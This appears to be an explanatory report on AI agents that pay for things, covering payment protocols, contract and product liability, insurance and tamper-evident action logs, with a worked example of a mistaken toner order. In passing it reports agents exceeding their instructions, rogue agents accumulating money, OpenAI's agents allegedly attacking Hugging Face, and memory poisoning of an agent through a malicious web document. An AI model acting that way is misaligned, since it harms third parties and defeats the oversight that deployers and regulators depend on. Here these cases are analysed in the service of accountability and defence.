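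TechNode Global reports that Juniper Research put the value of agent purchases in 2026 at $8 billion. Global online retail sales are roughly $7 trillion a year, so Mastercard's 0.2 percent would be about $14 billion. That is nearly twice Juniper's figure, but either amount would be a tiny share of online retail.

Checkout inside chatbots has had a difficult start. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 and scaled it back the following March, leaving shops to use their own checkouts. Google offers purchases inside Gemini and its AI search mode, but according to AP2's documentation, delegated purchases are expected to become important only "in the near future". The software company Lumar (2026) found no verified production use of AP2 outside Google as of 28 July. In Europe, Mastercard had completed "several" live payments by an agent in 2026, according to The Paypers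 (2026).

Counts of stablecoin payments need even more caution. An x402 payment can be worth a fraction of a cent, and a developer can send thousands of them between their own wallets to test software or make a project look popular. A million payments of a tenth of a cent would total only $1,000. The value that independent buyers pay to independent sellers is a much better measure than the number of transactions, but it is harder to determine because one person can control many addresses.

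### Is payment infrastructure holding agents back?

Use of agent payments has not visibly jumped since the card schemes arrived. Mastercard announced in 2025 that all its US cardholders would be able to use agent payments before that year's holiday season. By the following July, agents still accounted for only 0.4 percent of online purchases. The comparison is imperfect, since access to agent payments doesn't help a cardholder at a shop that refuses agents, and AP2 has been used too little to test. But a lack of ways to pay is not the main constraint.

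Workarounds are also easy. A shopper can let an agent find a product and then press "buy" themselves, which takes a few seconds on a phone with a saved card. People already seem to do this. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) draws on a March survey of 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. McInerney said in September that Visa was "seeing adoption for shopping", as reported in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

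Payment companies tend to blame a lack of trust. Visa (2026) found that only 23 percent of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61 percent would trust Visa to handle agents' transactions. Visa ran the survey and has an interest in the second result. Survey results also depend on the question. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42 percent of consumers would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. People may well trust an agent with some purchases, such as washing powder, but not with others, such as a sofa.

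PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects trust to grow as people see agents make purchases correctly. This is plausible, but trust alone will not create demand. If paying takes five seconds, even a perfectly trusted agent saves only five seconds. The benefit is much larger when the buyer cannot be present, as with tickets that sell out in minutes, or when someone has to approve hundreds of routine payments. Visa expects automatic payment of business invoices to be among the first uses to catch on, which fits this explanation.

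Agents also need shops to let them buy and to supply accurate information on stock, prices and products. Card networks cannot secure either by issuing better tokens. From 20 February 2026, eBay banned outside agents that buy without a person involved, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics*, and Amazon has blocked several agents.

Dispute law probably matters less for now, because few consumers know the definition of an unauthorised payment and the sums are small. It matters more to shops and banks, which would face thousands of disputes if agents became common. Consumers seem to hold back mainly because letting an agent pay offers little extra benefit, and partly because of distrust and reluctant shops. The benefit is larger for the office-supply firm, where payment takes 10 minutes an order, and the firm can already let an agent pay with a virtual card.

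### Limiting agents' access to money

Hadfield and colleagues worry more about agents accumulating money than about agents being unable to pay. They fear that criminals will instruct agents to gather as much financial power as possible, faster than regulators can keep up, and that rogue agents may one day do so without being told to. They point out that the new payment protocols standardise how agents make transactions but do not address accumulation. An AP2 mandate, for example, limits what an agent may spend for one user, but not how much it may earn or hold.

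Governments could therefore restrict agents' access to payment systems. Hadfield and colleagues suggest compliance checks before an agent can transact, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. The main objection, which they also raise, is that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where an agent can open a wallet without identification, nobody can reverse a payment, and oversight is weak.

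They propose training agents to refuse cryptocurrencies, or at least unregulated ones, unless a human explicitly tells them otherwise. They prefer this to extending identity checks across the whole economy, which they consider onerous and hard to apply evenly. Such training could stop an ordinary agent from starting to use cryptocurrency on its own, but it would do little against a criminal, who can give the explicit instruction or retrain a model whose weights are public.

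The objection is stronger against a general ban than against targeted limits. An agent that moves to crypto still has to find sellers who accept crypto or convert it into ordinary money, and regulated exchanges check their customers' identities. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can also freeze funds at a particular address, so stablecoins are easier to police than most cryptocurrencies. These controls will weaken if more sellers accept stablecoins directly from unidentified agents, which x402 makes easy.

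Limits that apply only to large balances, or to accounts with no identified owner, would give honest users little reason to leave the regulated system. These limits would hardly affect the office-supply firm, since its agent spends from an account in the firm's name and doesn't need to hold money of its own.

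## Deciding who bears the loss when an agent errs

Suppose the $500 limit existed only in the supplies agent's instructions, and the shop accepted the $4,800 order and delivered 120 toner cartridges. The firm needed 12, so it has spent $4,320 on cartridges it didn't want. It could argue that the order doesn't bind it, claim the money from the agent's developer, or ask an insurer to pay.

### Does the order bind the firm?

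In the United States, AI agents can very probably form contracts without a person reviewing them. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. New York has its own law on electronic signatures, but the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* suggests that courts there could reach a similar result through the federal E-SIGN Act.

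UETA's official comment gives an example much like the toner order. A company's computer automatically orders goods when it receives certain stock information, and the order is the company's own, just as if an employee had typed it. According to the comment, the intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The firm therefore can't avoid the contract by showing that no human wanted 120 cartridges.

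Proskauer points out that this reasoning assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer might instead design an agent to favour shops that pay the developer. The drafters had also heard objections to a strict rule. TinyFish, which builds web agents, describes a 1999 memorandum that proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts but allowing defences for malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final act includes no such list of defences.

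UETA does let people undo some errors, though lawyers disagree about which ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the act as allowing individuals to cancel an agent's purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct the error. The act's official comment covers only human errors made while dealing with the other side's program. On that reading, a shopper who types 120 instead of 12 into a shop's chatbot could cancel, but a shopper whose own agent makes the same mistake could not. To cancel, the shopper must act promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The comment seems the safer guide for the supplies firm.

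Under the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern most other errors. American courts usually release a party from its own mistake only if that party had not taken on the risk and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be unconscionable. The firm could argue that the shop should have questioned an order for 120 cartridges because it had always sold the firm 12. The shop could reply that a firm accepts the risk of odd orders when it lets software order unsupervised. The firm would have a much better case if the order were for 12,000 cartridges.

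Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that an exchange was wrong to reverse cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court looked at what the programmer had known. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer cannot predict each order.

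### Why the shop should know the limit

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, which means a person or company with authority to act for another, but courts may still borrow from agency law. Under that law, a firm whose employee ordered $4,800 of toner despite a $500 limit would normally have to pay if its own conduct had led the shop to believe that the employee had authority. This rule, called apparent authority, would not protect a shop that knew about the limit.

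A limit that the shop can see, in a supply agreement or an access token, therefore protects the firm better in a dispute than one in the agent's instructions. The firm could also agree with the shop that orders above $500 need the office manager's confirmation. Under UETA, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the firm follows it but the shop doesn't, the firm can cancel an order that the procedure would have caught.

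Noticing the error early also helps the firm. If it cancels before the cartridges ship, the shop can usually claim only its losses from the cancellation, such as lost profit, rather than the full price. After delivery, the firm depends mainly on the shop's returns policy.

### Can the firm recover from the developer?

The firm deployed the agent itself, so its obvious claim is against the developer, but their contract probably leaves the loss with the firm. According to Proskauer, the terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to indemnify the developer, which means covering its costs if someone else sued over their use. Many software contracts also cap the developer's liability at the fees the customer recently paid. If the firm pays $50 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it could recover at most $600.

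A court can refuse to enforce terms that are hidden or grossly unfair, but it is less likely to do so for a business than for a consumer. Competition might lead developers to offer better terms. Proskauer notes that in 2023 several large AI companies began to protect customers against copyright claims over AI output. A developer could similarly promise to refund purchases above a customer's stated limit, at least where its software was supposed to enforce it.

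If the contract doesn't help, the firm might sue the developer for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or under product liability, which covers harm from defective products. In most states, the economic loss rule would block either claim. The rule generally prevents buyers from using such claims to recover money lost because a product worked badly, and leaves those losses to the contract. It covers the toner order because the order injured nobody and damaged nothing.

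### When the agent harms someone else

A firm that uses an agent may be liable to people outside the firm, who have not agreed to the developer's terms. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the airline argued that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

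TinyFish rightly calls the ruling narrow. It concerned careless misinformation, not whether software can commit a company to a purchase, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. But it is a clear warning to deployers that customers will treat a chatbot's answers as the company's own.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose hiring software many employers use, after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, not its software, acted as the employers' agent, because they had given the company part of the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling shows that a supplier can face a claim from people who never bought its product, though the judge did not find that Workday had discriminated.

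Unpredictability is also a poor defence. Blycha and colleagues argue that negligence law requires companies to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Since published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions, a company ought to know that its own agent might do so. California has gone further by barring, since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

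### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pay for certain harm that a defect causes, even if it took care, and it cannot use contract terms to avoid paying the victim. The directive covers physical injury, psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction of data not used for work.

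Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. According to Blycha and colleagues, a court judging whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning after release. A developer may therefore be liable for behaviour the agent learned only after it was sold.

None of this would help with the toner, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses and lets only individuals, not companies, claim. The table gives contrasting cases.

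| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss at first | Claim against the developer in the US | Claim under the new EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's agent buys too much toner | The firm | Mostly limited to the contract | No |
| A shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy | The customer, who can claim from the shop | Mostly for the shop, under its contract | No |
| The agent orders the wrong cleaning chemical and a visitor is hurt | The visitor, who can claim from the firm if it was careless | Possible in negligence or product liability | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused the injury |
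| A household's agent deletes the family photos | The family | Mostly limited by the terms of use | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion |

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. If a government misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. They would have to rely on older national rules, under which it was often unclear whether software was a product. A company that sells an agent across Europe therefore needs to check each country's law.

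A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who claim that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree.

Incidents involving agents have since revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the main parties are divided. National law still governs fault claims.

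### American lawsuits and bills

American states have begun to sue AI developers directly. On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It argues that this conduct makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

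The public nuisance claim matters because the state can bring it without a contract with OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California also wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. One hundred violations by each of the two defendants would cost $500,000, while a million each, perhaps one for each person misled, would cost $5 billion. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover its costs.

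Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case is about what ChatGPT allegedly told users, not purchases or other actions by agents. A ruling on strict liability could still affect agents, because American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product.

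Two Senate bills from 2025 differ widely on developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue developers under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from many civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. If the bills have not become law when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, they will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

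### Will an insurer pay?

A standard business policy would probably not pay for the toner, even if a person had ordered it. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, and cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and system failures. None of these covers an honest purchasing mistake. The loss might also be smaller than the deductible, the part of each claim the business pays itself.

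Insurance is more useful when an agent harms someone else, but insurers have begun to limit that cover. Many older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover such harm by default. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. A firm should therefore check for new exclusions at each renewal.

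Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began to offer AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. These insurers usually assess the system first, and some pay only if it performs worse than it did in that assessment. For the supplies agent, a policy might start paying once costly errors exceeded two per 1,000 orders, or about five a year. The firm would bear the cost of the agent's usual errors and be covered only if the agent's performance got worse.

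Insurers also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about rollbacks, which undo an agent's transactions. Gilbert + Tobin highlights their suggestion that users pay a premium and part of each loss. A $500 deductible, for example, would give the office manager a reason to check unusual orders.

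### Why a small average loss can be hard to insure

The firm could bear the risk itself. It places 2,400 orders a year, so at one costly error per 1,000 orders it should expect 2.4 errors a year. If each costs the full $4,800, the expected annual loss is $11,520. The agent saves 45 minutes an order, or 1,800 hours a year, worth $54,000 at $30 an hour. These figures are illustrative and leave out the agent's price and the time spent checking its work. On these numbers, the firm saves more than it loses unless costly errors exceed about 4.7 per 1,000 orders.

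The expected loss is probably an overestimate, because the firm would have bought 12 of the cartridges anyway. If the shop takes back the other 108 for a 15 percent fee, each error costs $648 and the expected yearly loss is about $1,560. But if errors are independent, the firm has roughly a one-in-ten chance of five or more in a year, which would cost at least $24,000 without returns.

An insurer with many such customers can absorb their losses, provided they do not all occur at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 identical firms and pays $4,800 per error. In the table's first case, each agent makes mistakes independently. In the second, all the firms use the same agent, which works perfectly in most years. But each year there is a one-in-20 chance that a faulty update makes every copy place 48 bad orders before anyone stops it.

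| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per firm | $11,520 a year | $11,520 a year |
| Total claims in a typical year | About $115 million | None |
| Total claims in the worst year out of 20 | About $116 million | $2.3 billion |

If agents' errors are independent, an insurer that charges each firm slightly more than $11,520 will almost always collect enough to pay its claims. But if the errors come from a shared fault, the same premiums would cover only a twentieth of the claims in the bad year, and the insurer would need about $2.2 billion in reserve to pay the rest. If investors wanted 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, each firm's premium would rise by about $10,900, almost doubling.

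Hurricanes create a similar problem, but an insurer can spread that risk by covering houses in different regions. This works less well for agents, because those in different regions may all run on the same model. Hijacking can also cause many losses at once, as in Chan's example of the inventory agents. Insurers can respond by limiting what they pay for any one event or by covering customers who use different models. They can also exclude AI altogether, which is easier than working out how many of their customers depend on the same developer.

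### Does unclear liability slow deployment?

Blycha and colleagues argue that holding deployers strictly liable, without infrastructure to help them manage and insure the risk, would impede the use of agents. JPMorgan's decision to block outside agents from customer accounts offers some support for this view, though security was probably the bank's greater concern. In October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the agents were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. ActuIA reports that the bank had also warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details, so its position on liability was already clear when it blocked the agents.

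Limiting what an agent can do may matter more to a bank than new liability law. According to Hong, in August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits reduced the possible loss enough for the bank to go ahead under existing law.

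The opposing argument is that unclear liability speeds up deployment, because companies can keep the benefits of agents and leave other people with the losses. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes this case against OpenAI, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". If an agent saves its user $54,000 a year but causes $60,000 of harm to strangers who are unlikely to win compensation, the user gains by keeping it, although people as a whole would be better off without it.

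*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that companies were already using autonomous agents for real transactions, although no jurisdiction had a liability framework for them. Cars, too, spread well before liability insurance became compulsory. Ordinary contract and negligence rules still apply to what agents do.

Uncertainty about liability therefore discourages a bank or hospital that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes, but has little effect on a company that expects third parties to pay. For the supplies firm, the law is fairly clear and mostly unfavourable, yet the agent is still worth using. Unclear liability is probably not holding back routine purchasing, but it may be holding back uses where one error could ruin the deployer and no insurer will cover the loss.

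### Four ways to allocate losses

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took reasonable care. This gives the company reason to prevent failures that no court could trace to carelessness, and the agent's price then reflects the harm it does. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers of some AI models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not users, if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law or been negligent.

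One objection to strict liability is that users would take less care. The supplies firm can prevent the $4,800 order by setting a free spending limit on its card, while the developer may not know how much toner the firm needs. But a court can reduce a careless user's compensation. The concern about insurance is harder to answer, because strict liability compensates nobody if the company cannot pay. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for injuries to outsiders and for faults that affect many customers at once, which the developer is best placed to prevent.

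Fault-based liability, the usual American rule, requires companies to take only precautions that are worth their cost. If each order carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $4,800 loss to someone else, the expected harm is $4.80. A five-minute review costs $2.50 in staff time, so it is worthwhile if it catches more than about half of the errors. A company that skipped such a review might well be negligent, but this is hard to prove when the evidence is inside the company's own systems. Courts could reduce this problem by ordering disclosure, or by presuming fault when a company has kept no usable records.

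A safe harbour protects companies from some claims if they follow an approved standard. A small firm would know what it has to do, and would be rewarded for setting limits on its agents now instead of after a lawsuit. However, the standard could become outdated within months as agents improve, and companies would have an incentive to lobby for a weak one. Victims would also go uncompensated whenever a compliant agent harmed them. A better version would presume that a company that met the standard had taken reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. It could also require the company to carry insurance.

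Legal personhood would allow someone to sue the agent itself. Hadfield and colleagues describe two proposals for companies run by agents. Delaware introduced one in July, for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", and the other, a bill backed by President Javier Milei, was before Argentina's Congress in August. Hadfield and colleagues see some advantages to personhood, since businesses might be more willing to deal with an agent they could sue for breaking a contract, and the law could give the agent duties and tax its earnings.

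They also doubt that personhood is necessary, since existing law can already hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. Their main worry is that owners would use the agent's company to escape liability. If the supplies agent had its own company with $1,000 in the bank, the shop could recover at most $1,000 of an unpaid $4,800 bill, unless a court made the owners pay the rest. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce the problem, but keeping the office-supply firm responsible for its agent's orders would be simpler.

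## Recording what an agent did

If the supplies firm argues with the shop or the developer over 120 toner cartridges, each side will need evidence of what the agent did. An action log records an agent's steps in enough detail to reconstruct what it did and on whose authority. Outsiders such as judges and insurers are the hardest readers to satisfy, because they don't know the firm's systems and have no reason to trust whoever kept the log.

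*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that a reader of an agent's records must know to reach a verdict: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. The paper argues that if any one of these is missing, nobody can properly hold the system to account.

### What the log has to contain

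| A stranger's question | What answers it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's identifier, and the versions of its model and instructions | Nobody can tell whether a later update fixed the fault |
| For whom? | The name of the principal | The shop may pursue the wrong party |
| Under what authority? | The permission, its limits and who granted it | An unauthorised order looks like an authorised one |
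| What did it read? | The files, web pages and stored memories, as they stood at the time | A wrong stock list looks like a mistake by the agent |
| Which tools did it call? | Each tool's name, the exact details sent and the reply | "Order placed" hides the quantity |
| What changed? | The state of the affected records before and after | Nobody knows what to undo |
| Who approved? | The person, the time and what their screen showed | A blind approval looks like an informed one |

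What the agent read is easy to overlook. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A log that began on the morning of the toner order would not include a document the agent had read weeks earlier.

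A single missing field can make a log useless for answering a particular question. Suppose the firm requires the office manager to approve any order above $500. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the $4,800 order broke the rule, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a computer can check, but not for vaguer rules such as "buy only what the office needs", which the toner order most clearly broke.

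### The toner order, entry by entry

Suppose the firm's ordering server blocks any order above $500 until the office manager approves it. A good log of the mistaken order might look like this made-up example.

| Entry | Time | Who or what acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02 | Firm's scheduler | Started the supplies agent, copy 7, with its model and instruction versions, for the firm, under the office manager's permission of 1 December (at most $500 an order) |
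| 2 | 10:00:05 | Agent | Read the stock list: toner, 2 left, reorder 12 |
| 3 | 10:00:09 | Agent | Read the shop's page: $40 a cartridge, "also in cartons of 10" |
| 4 | 10:00:14 | Agent | Called "create order": toner, quantity 120, total $4,800 |
| 5 | 10:00:14 | Ordering server | Blocked the call because the total exceeded $500 |
| 6 | 10:00:20 | Agent | Asked for an exception; the screen read "Toner reorder is over the limit. Approve?" |
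| 7 | 10:03:41 | Office manager | Approved |
| 8 | 10:03:43 | Agent | Repeated the call; the shop accepted 120 cartridges for $4,800 |
| 9 | 10:03:45 | Agent | Changed the stock list from "none on order" to "120 on order" |

A stranger could tell from these entries that the stock list was right and that the shop accepted exactly what the agent ordered. The mistake arose between entries 3 and 4, and the cartons of 10 are a plausible cause, since 12 times 10 is 120. The office manager approved the order, but her screen didn't show the quantity or the total.

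If the log left out entries 5 to 7, the purchase would look like a routine order that nobody had questioned. Nian and colleagues find that existing tools often omit or poorly represent retries, approvals and handovers between agents.

Even the full log doesn't show why the agent chose 120. The model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not match what produced the choice, so an investigator should treat it only as a lead. Running the agent again on the same inputs without the words about cartons would be more informative.

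*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this kind of test into an auditing system for groups of agents and robots. The system reports an action as a cause only if replaying events without it makes the bad outcome less likely. The replay is exact only when the investigator can rerun the same model and software under fixed conditions. With a commercial model, the firm would have to repeat the test many times and compare how often the mistake recurred with and without the action. Neither method would work if the developer had withdrawn that version of the model.

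### Making alterations visible

After a costly mistake, someone at the firm might be tempted to change 120 to 12 in entries 4 and 8 and blame the shop. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short digest that changes completely if a single character changes. The digest of entry *n* is *d*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *d*ₙ₋₁), where *H* is the hash function, *e*ₙ is the entry's text and *d*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's digest.

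1. The logging software calculates a digest of entry 1 and copies it into entry 2.
2. It calculates a digest of entry 2, including the copied digest, and puts that in entry 3. It continues in this way to the end of the log.
3. If someone later changes the quantity in entry 4, the digest of that entry no longer matches the copy in entry 5.

Anyone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later digest in well under a second, so the firm has to send the latest digest regularly to an outsider, such as its accountant. A rewritten log would then end in a different digest from the one the accountant holds.

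Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a chain of digests, and digitally signed entries. Signatures let outsiders check the log without relying on the system that produced it. But if the firm holds the signing key, it can rewrite the entries and sign them again, so even a signed log needs a copy of the digest kept outside the firm.

A perfect chain of digests proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider received the digest. If faulty software records 12 while sending 120 to the shop, the chain preserves the false entry. It also can't reveal an event that was never logged. Du and Chen's guarantees likewise assume that nobody steals a signing key and that all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel. If the office manager phoned the shop to change the order, the call would not be in the log.

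Making records tamper-evident adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, which they built to check each tool call before it runs and write a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. An order with 40 calls would take about a third of a second longer, while a single response from a model often takes several seconds.

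Aegis also blocks suspicious calls, which has a larger drawback. It stopped all 48 attacks the researchers selected, but it also blocked 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. If false alarms were independent and equally likely on every call, about 38 percent of orders requiring 40 calls would have at least one false alarm. A firm could avoid these interruptions by turning off the blocking and keeping the record.

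### Where to keep the record

Most software already writes an application log, a file of short messages that developers use to find faults. For the toner order, it might contain only "create order failed" and, three minutes later, "create order succeeded". The developer decides what the log records, and an administrator can usually edit it.

A trace is more structured. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format in which a trace covers one job and contains a "span" for each step. Each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that triggered it. The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the agent, the model and the tool. In late 2025 the project still classed these conventions as in development, so the names could change. The conventions had no standard field for the authority behind an action or for a person's approval.

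Because prompts and the details of tool calls can be sensitive, the conventions leave them out unless the developer chooses to record them. A default trace would therefore show that the agent called "create order" but not that it asked for 120 cartridges. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow steps, but the firm might discard a trace it later needs.

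The firm could instead have a third party hold the log, or keep the log itself and give the third party only the digests.

| Choice | What it would show about the toner order | Who could alter it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Perhaps only that an order failed and another succeeded | The firm's administrators, or the company that hosts the agent |
| OpenTelemetry trace | The sequence of steps and, if switched on, the quantity | The same people, unless the firm adds protection |
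| Full log held by a third party | Everything the firm sent | The third party |
| Full log at the firm, digests held outside | Everything the firm recorded | Nobody, once the digest has left the firm |

The last choice reveals nothing about the firm's business to the outsider, and it works with any format, including OpenTelemetry. A firm of 40 people probably won't build its own log, because the company that hosts its agent already keeps one. But that company may also be the developer, which would make it the firm's opponent in a dispute. The firm should therefore export the log regularly, with the quantities included, and email each day's digest to its accountant.

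### Records that stop at the company's edge

The firm's log ends when the order goes to the shop. The shop has its own record, the developer may hold the model's inputs and outputs, and the card issuer usually sees only the shop and the total. Each company uses its own names and clock and deletes data on its own schedule. If the firm's log has 12 and the shop's has 120, both chains of digests could be intact, and neither would show which number was sent.

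OpenTelemetry can pass a trace number with a request, so that the shop's records carry the same number as the firm's. This would help investigators match the two, but the shop would still have to agree to disclose its records.

Longer chains of agents are harder to trace. When the supplies agent's request reaches a wholesaler through a comparison company's agent, the wholesaler's log may name only the comparison company. Nian and colleagues found this weakness in their own tool, which records the agent that makes a call but not everyone who delegated the task. Details are also lost when someone copies an agent's output into an email or report. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all the records.

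One method that Nian and colleagues describe hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing, so that some of the lost information can be recovered from the text itself. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87 percent of word fragments to the right agent. But in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy was 22 to 24 percent, about what random guessing would give. The method works only on text, so it would not recover the quantity in a tool call.

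Du and Chen propose to prevent the gaps instead. In their design, each party signs its messages and names the earlier messages it is acting on. A shared record stores all the messages, and the machine vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator each hold the same digest, so each can check the record but not rewrite it. This could suit a warehouse, where one operator can require every supplier to take part, but a shop is unlikely to join a separate system for each of its customers.

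For an ordinary purchase, a signed receipt is a simpler solution. If the shop signs a statement that it received an order for 120 cartridges, and the firm logs the statement, neither can plausibly claim the order was for 12. AP2, Google's payment protocol, already provides for such receipts.

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of failures in groups of agents. The best methods that used a language model to judge the log identified the agent responsible 53.5 percent of the time and the step responsible only 14.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason to record explicitly who did what rather than try to infer it later.

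### How much organisations record today

There is little direct evidence on how good agents' logs are. Nian and colleagues ran Agent Audit, another of their tools, on six prominent open-source agent projects. The tool examines code without running it. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues treat these findings as a sign that logging is poor too, since an attacker who can take over a system may also be able to falsify its records. The concern is reasonable, but the scan didn't measure logging, and a project with a dozen security flaws could still keep an excellent log. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier, and the total depends on how much code each project contains. Some of the six projects were built for research, and none is a commercial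 product. They acknowledge that the scan is indirect and that others should repeat it with independent tools.

In surveys, companies are asked more directly, although the figures need careful tracing. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that 38 percent of organisations monitor AI traffic end to end (prompts, tool calls and outputs) and 17 percent monitor traffic between agents. It attributes both figures to a survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, an AI agent security group, citing an article in Help Net Security.

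That article, Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), contains neither figure. The EY finding it mentions is about how much money large companies have lost to AI failures. Both figures appear in Vineet's *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*, which describes a survey by his employer, Akto. Digital Commerce 360 reported the 38 percent figure in December 2025, three months before the Help Net Security article. The figures therefore almost certainly come from Akto.

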